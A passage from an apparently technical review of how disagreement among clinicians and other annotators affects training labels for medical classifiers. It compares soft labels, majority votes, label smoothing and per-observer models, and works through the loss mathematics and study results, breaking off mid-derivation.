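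This objection is strong against accepting variation in patient care but weaker against recording it in a dataset. The formula requires a true value, and Kahneman and his coauthors distinguish predictions, which aim at a true value, from evaluations such as criminal sentences, which have none. Deciding whether to count a borderline plasma cell may be closer to an evaluation. Kahneman and his coauthors also object to noise in evaluations, because similar people should receive similar treatment, but a rule can make treatment consistent without making diagnoses more accurate.

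Anyone who wants to reduce noise has to measure it first, which requires several independent answers to the same case. A dataset that contains only the majority label does not show the variation that *Noise* describes.

### Judging labels by their usefulness

At least for diseases whose causes are poorly understood, Starke and colleagues propose judging medical AI by whether it helps patients instead of asking which label matches an objective truth. They draw on the pragmatist William James, who tied truth to usefulness, and the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. For Chang, a statement is true in a given situation if people need it for activities that fit together and achieve their aims. He adds that wishful thinking or mere agreement can't make an activity succeed, so the world still limits what can count as true.

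Starke and colleagues developed their proposal to deal with biased training data. They compare a diagnostic program that ignores ethnicity with one that uses it, and would choose whichever led to better treatment results. They expect ethnicity to be useful for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. They expect using ethnicity to do harm in diagnosing schizophrenia, unless developers use it to correct the known overdiagnosis.

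A pragmatist could apply the same idea to a split vote. If pathologists disagree about whether a breast lesion is atypia or DCIS, the pragmatist would ask which label leads to treatment that leaves patients better off. This question can have an answer even when the boundary between the two categories is a convention. But investigators see only the result of the treatment each patient received. A woman who stays well after surgery might have stayed well without it, so her recovery doesn't show that the more serious label was right. Investigators would need to compare similar groups of patients given different treatments, ideally in a randomized trial.

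Starke and colleagues add that usefulness is hard to measure, especially in psychiatry, where it may include symptoms, time in hospital and the patient's own sense of well-being. A label could also help most patients while harming a minority, so they suggest giving priority to those who are worst off. They accept that this approach isn't needed for some diseases, such as type 1 diabetes, where doctors know how the cause, symptoms and treatment are connected. Deslandes and colleagues consider basing endometriosis labels on later improvement, but warn that this may be impractical because symptoms don't match the severity of the disease.

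Expert labels can also leave out much of what makes experts useful. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a large American hospital evaluating five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. The researchers distinguish the experts' "know-what", the answers that became labels, from their "know-how", the practices they use to deal with uncertainty in daily work. The tools had learned only from the answers. Vote shares would preserve more of those answers, including the minority ones, but not what the experts do when they are unsure.

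## Training a classifier on the full spread of opinions

A developer who has kept every observer's answer can train on all of them without changing the classifier or the loss function. The classifier then learns to output the probability that a randomly chosen observer would give each diagnosis. If the developer trains it on majority labels instead, it learns the probability that each diagnosis would be the majority label, which is usually closer to 0 or 1.

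### Soft labels and the average loss

Take the earlier example of a mole that three of five observers call melanoma and two call benign, and let q be the probability that the classifier gives to melanoma. The cross-entropy loss is −log q against a melanoma label and −log(1 − q) against a benign one. The average over the five labels is

(3/5)(−log q) + (2/5)(−log(1 − q)) = −(0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q))

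This is exactly the loss against a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can enter the mole five times with one label each, or once with its vote share, and the average loss is the same. To find the output with the lowest loss, set the slope to zero:

−0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) = 0, so q = 0.6

For any number of diagnoses, let vₖ be the vote share of diagnosis k and qₖ the classifier's output for it. The loss then splits into two parts:

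−Σ vₖ log qₖ = −Σ vₖ log vₖ + Σ vₖ log(vₖ / qₖ)

The part that contains only vote shares is their entropy, which measures how divided the observers are and doesn't change with training. The part that compares vₖ with qₖ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the outputs equal the vote shares and positive otherwise. For this mole, the entropy is 0.67, and an output of 0.99 adds a divergence of 1.18. Researchers often report the divergence alone to show how closely a classifier's outputs match the observers' votes.

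Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen observer would call a mole of this kind melanoma, which may differ from the probability that the mole is melanoma. Over many such moles, the average vote share approaches p, and so does the classifier output with the lowest loss.

### One label from a random observer

The best output is the same if only one randomly chosen observer labels each case. When p is 0.7, about 70% of the cases contribute a loss of −log q and 30% contribute −log(1 − q), so the average loss is again lowest when q is 0.7. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that, in general, a single random label and a soft label have the same expected loss.

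Additional observers reduce the random variation in training without changing the average adjustment. At each step, training adjusts the classifier's score for a case in proportion to q − y, where q is the classifier's current output and y is 1 for a melanoma label and 0 for a benign one. If q is 0.5, a melanoma label gives −0.5 and a benign label gives +0.5. If the probability p of a melanoma label is 0.7, the average is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, which is also what a soft label of 0.7 gives. The variance is p(1 − p) = 0.21 with one observer and 0.21/5 = 0.042 with five.

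With more than two diagnoses, the total variance from using one random label is 1 − Σ pₖ². Ju and colleagues' disagreement score has the same form, so the images their method would discard are those where extra votes reduce the variance most.

A large network trained on a single label per case can memorize those labels, a drawback that the expected loss does not show. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained networks on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 50 people. They gave the network one randomly drawn vote per photograph and varied how often they drew a new one. The loss against the full vote shares was 0.50 when they drew new votes before every pass through the data and 0.67 when they kept each vote for 50 passes, probably because of memorization. A developer with only one label per case therefore needs many cases, a simple classifier or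 some other protection against memorization.

### What majority voting changes

Majority voting changes the probability that the classifier learns. Suppose five independent observers look at each of many similar moles, and each observer has a 0.7 probability of saying melanoma. The majority label is melanoma if at least three of them say so, which has a probability of

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.84

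About 84% of these moles receive a melanoma label, so the classifier learns to output 0.84. This is a correct forecast of how often a panel of five would vote for melanoma. But a patient's next dermatologist would say melanoma only 70% of the time. Larger panels increase the difference:

| Chance that one observer says melanoma | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
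| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Below 50% the effect runs the other way, so a probability of 30% becomes 16% with five observers.

If the disagreement is error, majority voting can improve the classifier by moving its output from 0.7 to 0.84. Suppose every mole of this kind is a melanoma and each observer misses it 30% of the time. The correct output is then 1, and 0.84 is closer to it than 0.7 is. Majority voting removes errors when observers make them independently and are usually right. But if 70% accurately describes how divided dermatologists are, voting makes the classifier overconfident.

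### The cost of majority labels when the model fits

Cheng and colleagues worked out what is lost by training on majority labels when there are many cases. Their model uses a weighted sum of each case's features. The relative sizes of the weights determine which diagnosis the classifier rates most likely, and their overall size determines its confidence. Doubling every weight doubles the log odds but doesn't change which diagnosis is rated most likely.

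With enough cases, training on majority labels gives a classifier the right relative weights, but makes them all too large by a factor that grows roughly with √m, where m is the number of observers. For cases close to an even split, using the majority label of five observers multiplies the log odds by about 1.9, and using that of eleven multiplies them by about 2.7.

The square root comes from the random variation in vote shares. Near an even split, the vote share of m observers has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√m, so the majority is uncertain only when p is within roughly that distance of one half. Quadrupling the number of observers halves this range, so the classifier's output must rise from near 0 to near 1 twice as steeply.

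Cases outside this range provide little information about exactly where the boundary between the diagnoses is. If p is 0.9 for one mole and 0.99 for another, a panel of eleven will nearly always call both melanoma, so the majority labels won't show the difference. About 1/√m of the cases still provide useful information.

Cheng and colleagues summarize the results for normally distributed features. In this table, "variance" is the random error in the relative weights, which affects how accurately the classifier separates the diagnoses:

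| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model fits: variance | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Model fits: confidence | correct | inflated by about √m |
| Model does not fit: variance | stops falling as m grows | falls as 1/√m |
| Model does not fit: confidence | wrong by a roughly fixed factor | inflated by about √m |

When the model fits, going from one observer to 16 cuts the variance to about a sixteenth if the classifier is trained on all the labels, but only to about a quarter if it is trained on the majority labels.

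Majority labels do almost as well as the full set of opinions when observers are close to evenly divided on most cases. But when most cases are fairly clear, voting can remove so much disagreement that a single boundary separates the two labels perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so training has no stable solution.

A developer can't recover the original probabilities from majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that different panel sizes and different degrees of disagreement can produce the same pattern of majority labels. Someone who knew that five interchangeable observers had voted could convert a majority-label probability of 0.84 back to the original 0.7, but datasets don't always include that information. Cheng and colleagues describe a public set of skin images in which biopsies confirmed the malignant lesions and physicians labeled the benign ones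 by consensus. The published data don't record any disagreement behind the consensus.

Another option is to correct the classifier's outputs after training, using a separate set of cases with several labels each. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recommends fitting this correction to all the votes on each case, because using only the majority label overstates the probability of the most common answer. Its tests on skin lesions used simulated annotators, so they are weak evidence about real dermatologists.

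### When majority labels are safer

Training on all the labels works best when the classifier can represent how opinions vary from case to case. Suppose the probability that an observer says melanoma rises steeply as a mole looks more suspicious, then levels off at 0.9 because one answer in ten is a slip. A logistic curve keeps rising towards 1, so even the best-fitting curve is too high for some moles and too low for others.

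Each of these misfits shifts the estimated boundary a little. The shifts cancel out over all possible moles, but not exactly in any particular training set. Further opinions on the same moles don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of probabilities that the curve can't match. With n cases, the variance is roughly proportional to

(misfit + disagreement / m) / n

More observers reduce only the part due to disagreement. When that part is small, the developer needs more cases or a better model.

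Majority labels are less sensitive to the shape of the curve. With a large panel, a mole gets a melanoma label almost every time whether p is 0.75 or 0.9. The classifier only has to learn whether p is above or below one half, which it can do even with the wrong curve, so the variance from majority labels keeps falling as the panel grows. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider majority labels useful in practice when a developer can't model the observers' uncertainty correctly.

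This advantage applies only to the choice of diagnosis, and the probability remains inflated. The advantage also depends on every observer leaning towards the same diagnosis for a given case, which probably wasn't true of the dentists in Han and colleagues' data. When observers have different thresholds, a majority vote follows the middle observer's threshold, which may not be the best.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a compromise, which is to estimate the observers' curves or reliability from the data and then train on all the labels. If those estimates are good enough, the variance again falls as 1/m.

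### Experiments with photographs and text

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from online workers. Training on all the labels gave better accuracy and calibration than training on majority labels. The result was similar for 441 CIFAR-10H photographs on which at most 90% of people agreed. The two methods differed little on the full set of 10,000 photographs, because people were unanimous about more than 80% of them.

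Dawid and Skene's error model can supply a probability for each class (a soft label) or only the most probable class. In a simulation, classifiers trained on the probabilities made fewer errors. A developer who believes that every case has one true class may therefore still do better with soft labels.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares soft and majority labels on three datasets, none of them medical. One is a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H, one contains politeness ratings, and one asks whether one sentence follows from another. Lower divergence is better:

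| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |

The paper gives the average reduction in divergence as 32%, but the reductions calculated from these figures are 32%, 16% and 13%, which average 20%. Divergence fell significantly on all three datasets, while accuracy improved significantly only for the sentence pairs. Soft labels often have this effect, changing a classifier's confidence more than its choice of answer.

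When researchers collect new votes for an existing dataset, the resulting soft labels may also be more accurate than the old labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of corrected labels for three networks that classify handwritten digits. On the digits people disagreed about, replacing the old labels with new majority labels changed the networks' accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Replacing those majority labels with soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9 points.

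### Prostate cancer grading

Researchers have compared soft and majority labels in prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, using three categories, Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025), Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues collected 1,015 images of small tissue samples. Three pathologists marked areas of each image and gave an explanation for each area, such as "poorly formed glands". Each explanation belongs to one Gleason pattern.

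The researchers trained networks to predict the explanation for every pixel, using either the three pathologists' vote shares or their majority label as the target. They evaluated the networks with the Dice score, which is twice the area where two regions overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The macro version averages the score over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

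When the researchers grouped the predicted explanations into Gleason patterns, networks trained with cross-entropy loss had a macro Dice score of 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority labels.

Such a large gap probably comes more from the information lost in the majority vote than from the classifier's confidence. The pathologists gave three different answers for 13.6% of the tissue pixels, so the researchers had to leave these pixels out of the majority-label training. Rare explanations also lost most of their pixels. For four of them, only one pathologist chose the explanation in 88% to 95% of the pixels where at least one did.

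Majority voting can discard pathologists' agreement. Suppose two pathologists choose different explanations that both belong to pattern 4, while a third chooses one that belongs to pattern 3. No explanation has a majority, although two of the three pathologists agree on the pattern. A soft label assigns one third to each explanation, which adds up to two thirds for pattern 4.

The advantage of soft labels largely disappeared when the researchers trained networks directly on the Gleason patterns, where 97.5% of the tissue pixels had a majority label. It was also much smaller when they scored the networks on the explanations themselves. The study is good evidence against majority voting when there are many rare categories, but a developer working with two or three common diagnoses shouldn't expect a similar gain from soft labels.

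The paper's abstract gives another pair of Dice scores, 0.713 and 0.691. These compare training on explanations with training directly on Gleason patterns, so they don't measure the effect of soft labels. The pathologists also saw an existing Gleason score for each image, which may have increased their agreement. All the scores measure agreement with pathologists, not how the patients' cancers developed.

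Alain Jungo and colleagues had already found in 2018 that merging several observers' outlines before training made a network's uncertainty estimates less reliable.

### Recording a clinician's own doubt

Some developers use each clinician's confidence as well as, or instead of, a panel's votes. In *Label Uncertainty and Learning Using Partially Available Privileged Information*, a thesis on acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure, Reamaroon (2021) devised a way for physicians to grade how unsure they were of a diagnosis. The grades set the weight of each case in a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Training therefore penalizes mistakes on confidently diagnosed patients more heavily than those on doubtful ones.

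Weighting a label has a different effect from softening it. With cross-entropy, giving an ARDS label a weight of 0.6 changes its loss to −0.6 log q, where q is the predicted probability of ARDS. This loss is still lowest when q is 1. If physicians tentatively diagnosed ARDS in every patient of a certain kind, weighted training would still push the output for those patients towards 1, whereas a soft label of 0.6 would push it towards 0.6. Soft labels are therefore suitable when the classifier itself should be unsure. Weighting is more suitable when the labels may be wrong, because it reduces their effect on training.

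In *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information*, Gao, Wittrup and Najarian (2024) used ratings from 14 physicians on 3,055 chest X-rays. Two to four physicians rated each image from 1 (confident that it did not show ARDS) to 8 (confident that it did). The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.37. As a baseline, the researchers averaged each image's ratings and labeled the image ARDS if the average was at least 4.5.

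This rule gives the same label to an image rated 4 and 5 as to one rated 1 and 8, even though the physicians were unsure about the first image but confident and in disagreement about the second. A soft label based only on the average would be 0.5 for both images. To preserve this difference, the researchers gave their network the individual ratings as an extra input during training. This network performed better than networks trained on the averaged labels.

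Another approach lets clinicians answer "equivocal" and trains the classifier to recognize this as a third category. *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays* compares such a classifier with one that counted equivocal images as negative. The three-category version separated positive from negative images better. But the other classifier was a weak baseline, because counting equivocal images as negative trained it on definite answers that the clinicians did not give. A third category also doesn't show whether an equivocal image is more likely to be positive or negative.

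Radiologists often express doubt in their reports, with phrases such as "probable" or "cannot be excluded". In *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) converted this language into training targets for about 340,000 chest X-rays. They scored each finding from −3 for definitely absent to 3 for definitely present. A score of 0 became a target of 0.5, 1 became 0.71, 2 became 0.92, and 3 became 1.125. Negative scores became targets equally far below 0.5, down to −0.125.

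A target of 1.125 is not a probability. With this target, the loss falls without limit as the output approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards complete certainty about any finding that a radiologist stated firmly. This is a strange choice for a method meant to preserve uncertainty, since radiologists can be confident and wrong.

The method had the highest area under the ROC curve on 13 of 14 findings, beating the next best method by 0.05 to 2.1 percentage points. This area is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to one without it. It measures only how well the classifier ranks patients, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated. The competing methods also used different network designs, although Zhang and colleagues found that their smoothing method contributed more than the other component they tested.

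These targets record one radiologist's doubt about one image. A cautious radiologist may hedge about a finding that every colleague would accept, and colleagues may disagree with a confident report without anyone recording it.

### Why uniform label smoothing is different

Label smoothing produces soft labels without collecting several opinions on each case. It takes a small amount of probability from the recorded diagnosis and divides it equally among all the diagnoses. With K diagnoses and a smoothing rate α, the recorded diagnosis gets 1 − α + α/K and every other diagnosis gets α/K. For two diagnoses and a rate of 0.2, every label becomes 0.9 for the recorded diagnosis and 0.1 for the other, whether the observers were unanimous or nearly evenly divided.

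*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes two ways to make soft labels, label smoothing and collecting multiple annotations. It notes that multiple annotations cost more but let a classifier learn human ambiguity. It also describes soft labels as giving the highest probability to the correct class. Smoothing guarantees this only if the recorded label is correct, and annotators' votes can favor the wrong class.

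Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether smoothing can replace real votes. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli divided the test pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed and measured the divergence between the classifier's outputs and the votes:

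| Training target | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Majority label, smoothed by 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Majority label, smoothed by 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote share | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did best on the most disputed pairs, probably because the votes on them were close to evenly spread. But it more than doubled the divergence on the least disputed pairs, compared with training on vote shares.

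Kohli also tested whether the classifier was less certain about the pairs that divided people more. The correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.64 when it was trained on vote shares and 0.49 when it was trained on majority labels. None of the five smoothing rates gave a noticeably better result than majority labels. Smoothing every label by the same amount makes the classifier less confident overall, but gives it no information about which pairs are difficult.

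In a further test, Kohli trained a classifier on the votes of 80 people and compared the results with the votes of the other 20. The correlation was 0.58 for soft labels and 0.42 for smoothing. The classifier had therefore learned something about disagreement that also held for people whose votes were not in its training data. Whether the same is true of panels of clinicians would have to be tested on medical data.

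### Too few observers

Most medical datasets with several labels per case have only two or three. Two observers can produce only three vote shares (0, 0.5 and 1), and three observers can produce only four. If the probability p that an observer labels a mole as melanoma is 0.7, three observers will vote unanimously for melanoma 34% of the time and a majority will vote against it 22% of the time, so the vote share for a single mole is a poor estimate of p.

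These coarse labels are still useful for training, because the errors tend to cancel out over similar cases. Kohli measured how much of the improvement from 100 votes remained with fewer:

| Votes per item | Share of improvement in divergence | Share of improvement in correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes are often enough to estimate the probability of the most common answer, which has the largest effect on divergence. Identifying the cases that divide people takes many more votes. A developer who wants a classifier to refer disputed cases to a specialist may therefore need more observers than one who only wants better average probabilities. The exact figures come from ordinary readers judging sentences and may differ for radiologists.

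A developer can make labels from small panels less extreme by adding imaginary votes, which statisticians call a prior. If there are two diagnoses and the developer adds half a vote for each, three votes out of three become 3.5/4 = 0.875 instead of 1, and ten out of ten become 10.5/11 = 0.95. In Kohli's experiment, a similar prior made ten votes almost as good as 100 in terms of divergence, but it didn't significantly improve the correlation with disagreement.

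An even prior can give a rare disease too high a probability. If three observers all call a mole benign, a prior of half a vote for each diagnosis gives melanoma a probability of 0.5/4 = 12.5%. This would be far too high in a clinic where only 1% of moles are melanomas. A prior of 0.01 votes for melanoma and 0.99 for a benign mole gives 0.01/4 = 0.25%, which is more reasonable.

Developers must also decide whether to pay for more opinions or more cases. In Cheng and colleagues' model, if the classifier fits and trains on every label, the variance depends on the total number of labels. One label for each of 1,000 cases is then as informative as five labels for each of 200. If the developer reduces the five labels to a majority label, the 200 cases become less informative, because voting discards part of what the observers said. More cases are also better in real datasets because new patients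 expose the classifier to new forms of the disease. But the developer still needs several labels for some cases to find out how much observers disagree.

### One observer per hospital

Training on one label per case gives the right probabilities only if cases are assigned to clinicians at random. But radiologists usually read images from their own hospital. Suppose the radiologist at hospital A reports pneumonia in 30% of X-rays and the radiologist at hospital B reports it in 15%. Hospital A may have sicker patients, or its radiologist may need less evidence to diagnose pneumonia. If each radiologist reads only local images, there is no way to tell from the labels which explanation is correct.

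A network may also learn to recognize the hospital from features of its images, such as the contrast or the text markers in the corners. It could then output a higher probability of pneumonia for the same shadow in an image from hospital A than in one from hospital B. Each output would predict the local radiologist's answer well, but neither would be the probability that a randomly chosen radiologist would report pneumonia. At a third hospital, the outputs might not match the opinions of radiologists there or anywhere else.

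To find out whether two hospitals' pneumonia rates differ because of their radiologists or their patients, the developer needs both radiologists to read a random sample of images from each hospital without knowing the other's answer. If hospital A's radiologist reports pneumonia twice as often on the same images, the difference comes from the radiologists. If their rates match on the shared images, the hospitals probably have different patients. Even millions more labels won't settle the question if each radiologist reads only their own hospital's images.

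## Modelling individual observers and predicting disagreement

A vote share records how many observers chose each diagnosis, but not who they were. A developer who knows which observer gave each label can train a classifier to predict each observer's labels separately, or estimate which mistakes each observer tends to make. Another approach predicts how much observers will disagree about a case instead of predicting the diagnosis.

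### A separate output for each doctor

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) used 126,522 photographs of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists had graded them for diabetic retinopathy on the usual five-step scale, but only a few had graded each photograph. Two ophthalmologists gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, while one ophthalmologist grading it twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. Since doctors agreed with themselves more than with each other, some of the differences between them were probably stable enough for a neural network to learn.

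The network has one shared part, which extracts features from the photograph, and 31 separate sets of outputs. Thirty of these belong to the ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs each, and the last covers all the other doctors together. Each training photograph adjusts the shared part and the outputs of the doctors who graded it. For a new photograph, the network predicts all 31 opinions and averages them.

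In a second version, the network also learned how much weight to give each doctor. For each training photograph, Guan and colleagues combined the network's predictions for the doctors who had not graded it. They then adjusted the weights to bring this combination closer to the grades that the photograph had actually received. They tested every version on 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades:

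| Training method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades (a soft label) | 23.83% |
| Labels from an error model that estimates each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs, learned weights | 20.58% |

The weighted network also does better at screening. When set to catch 97% of the patients who need referral, it correctly clears 82.7% of the others, compared with 79.6% for the network trained on soft labels. Guan and colleagues conclude that modelling individual doctors works better than training on either the consensus or the averaged distribution.

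This challenges the use of plain soft labels. One possible reason for the gain is that a soft label depends on who happened to read the case. Suppose doctor A reports disease in 80% of photographs of a certain kind and doctor B in 40%, and A reads three quarters of them while B reads the rest. A network trained on the average of the available labels learns 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A network with a separate output for each doctor learns 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6 however many photographs each doctor read. Guan and colleagues give another reason, that a network learns more from each case if it has to predict each doctor's label.

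However, the equal-weights version still estimates the doctors' average opinion, so its success is evidence against one way of estimating that average, not against using the average as a target. The test also scored only a single grade per photograph, so it doesn't show which network better predicts how the doctors' opinions will vary.

The learned weights also have a weakness. They are higher for doctors whose predicted opinions match their colleagues' grades, so a doctor who regularly and correctly spotted tiny lesions that everyone else missed could be given a lower weight. The weights improved agreement with the adjudicated grades here, but a developer with a different panel would have to check that they still do.

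Guan and colleagues also tested the effect of random labeling mistakes by training a small network on handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels with other digits. Its error rate was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, the correct label was still the most common one for each digit, appearing 20% of the time compared with about 9% for each wrong label. A classifier can therefore become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data if their mistakes are spread randomly across the wrong labels.

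### Estimating the true class and each observer's errors

Tanno and colleagues combined a neural network with the confusion matrices of Dawid and Skene's error model. The network estimates pₖ(x), the probability that the true class of image x is k. With observer j's confusion matrix again written as θⱼ(k, l), the predicted probability that this observer will choose label l is

Σₖ pₖ(x) θⱼ(k, l)

Training adjusts the network and the matrices together until these predictions match the labels. For a new image, the developer uses only pₖ(x). The network can recognize similar images, so it can learn observers' habits even if each image has just one label.

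The labels alone don't show how to divide the disagreement between the cases and the observers. Suppose that observers call every mole of a certain kind melanoma 80% of the time. At least two explanations fit equally well:

| | Network's probability of melanoma | Observers' accuracy on each class | Predicted melanoma votes | Sum of the matrix diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases, perfect observers | 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 2.0 |
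| Certain cases, fallible observers | 1.0 | 80% | 80% | 1.6 |

To choose between such explanations, Tanno and colleagues add a regularizer, a penalty that makes training favor some solutions over others. The full loss is

−Σ log [Σₖ pₖ(xᵢ) θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)] + λ Σⱼ Σₖ θⱼ(k, k)

where the first sum covers every label yᵢⱼ that observer j gave to image i. The second term adds up the diagonals of the confusion matrices, which hold the observers' rates of correct labels, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training therefore looks for the least accurate observers who could still have produced the labels. In the example, it prefers 1.6 to 2.0 and so attributes all the disagreement to error.

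Tanno and colleagues prove that the penalty recovers the correct matrices if the network reproduces the observers' label probabilities exactly and if, on average across observers, each label is applied more often to its own class than to any other single class. They also assume that every image has one true class, so their result isn't evidence that disagreement is error.

Clear cases limit how much disagreement the model can attribute to observers. Each matrix applies the same error rates to every case of a class, so if the same observers are unanimous about some moles, a 20% error rate fits those moles badly. The network may then have to keep an output near 0.8 for the disputed moles. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that their model's assumption of a single truth fails when images are truly ambiguous, and that most disagreement arises in difficult cases, which a fixed error rate can't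 represent.

Their main comparison used photographs of animals and vehicles with labels from four simulated annotators, who were right only 45% of the time on average:

| Method | Accuracy, four labels per photograph | Accuracy, one label per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| Guan and colleagues' weighted outputs | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Confusion matrices, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
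| Confusion matrices with penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the matrices and only about one percentage point from the penalty. One simulated annotator consistently gave objects the wrong names. A confusion matrix can translate such labels back into the right ones, whereas a weighted average can only reduce their influence. The simulated annotators also followed the model's assumptions exactly, unlike real clinicians.

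Tanno and colleagues tested the method on real ultrasound images of the heart. Six sonographers and two non-experts had labeled each image as one of six standard views. The estimated matrices separated the experts from the non-experts and revealed two views that even experts confuse. The task suits the error model because an image usually does show a particular view. The researchers also took a label as correct only when their three most experienced sonographers agreed on it, which excluded the images those three disputed.

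### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Another way to study individual observers is to train a separate classifier on each one's labels. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* did this with grades that 11 consultants in Glasgow had given to the same 60 snapshots of intensive-care data. Each snapshot contained six values, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The grades ran from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe instability of the heart and circulation.

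The researchers applied the 11 classifiers to 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. The average kappa between pairs of classifiers was 0.26, and for one pair it was slightly below zero. The differences reflected the consultants' own grading habits. One consultant had graded 10% of the snapshots E and another 1.7%, and their classifiers gave that grade to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new records.

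Half of the new records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The researchers counted A as the correct label for the survivors and E for those who died. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254.

They then selected consultants by "learnability", measured by how well a classifier trained on a consultant's grades could reproduce those grades. Learnability ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A classifier trained on the majority vote of the consultants who scored above 0.7 had an F1 of 0.438, higher than almost all the classifiers trained on one consultant's grades. They suggest that grades with low learnability reflect inconsistent or complicated rules, which make the consensus worse.

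The scoring system could also explain this result. It counted any B, C or D as wrong, so a consensus that favored moderate grades would do badly even if those grades described the patients sensibly. A program that graded every patient A would have scored 0.5, more than either consensus. In a second experiment, the researchers followed patients over five hours and also tried a more lenient rule, under which an average grade of C or milder predicted survival and D or worse predicted death. All the classifiers did better under this rule than under the strict one, and the selected consensus was only slightly ahead of the full majority vote.

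A clinician's judgements can be learnable without being correct. A consultant who graded every patient C would be perfectly learnable, and the strict psychiatrist who gave nearly every chatbot answer the same score would also be easy to imitate. Conversely, an expert who considers subtle combinations of values may look inconsistent to a classifier that has only 60 examples.

The study's results support this caution. Across the consultants, the correlation between learnability and performance on the new records was 0.51 in the first experiment, but −0.51 under the lenient rule in the second. With only 11 consultants, neither figure is strong evidence of a relationship. Low learnability is a better reason to check a consultant's labels than to discard them. Classifiers trained on the labels of two of the most learnable consultants still agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.27), and the researchers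 accept that such differences may be valid and clinically useful.

### Predicting disagreement directly

Raghu and colleagues wanted to find patients who would benefit from a second opinion. A program for this purpose doesn't need to know which diagnosis is right. It only has to predict a disagreement score, the same measure that Ju and colleagues used to decide which images to remove:

U = 1 − Σ (vote share of each label)²

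To predict disagreement, a developer can either train a classifier on the vote shares and calculate U from its output, or train a program to predict U directly from the image.

The two methods can give different answers if the doctors had information that the program lacks. Suppose the doctors also saw each patient's medical history. Among patients whose photographs look alike, half have a history that leads 90% of doctors to diagnose disease, and half have one that leads 30% to do so. For two labels, U = 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a doctor diagnoses disease.

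| | p | U |
|---|---|---|
| First half of patients | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Second half of patients | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Average over patients | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Score calculated from the average p | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so its best output is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.48. The direct method learns the patients' average score, 0.30, which is the correct average level of disagreement. The classifier's score is higher because its output combines the doctors' disagreement about each patient with uncertainty about which group the patient belongs to.

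Raghu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The graph of U against p curves downwards. Jensen's inequality states that for such a function, the value at the average is at least as large as the average of the values. In the two-label case, the steps are short:

U(average p) = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])²

average U(p) = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]

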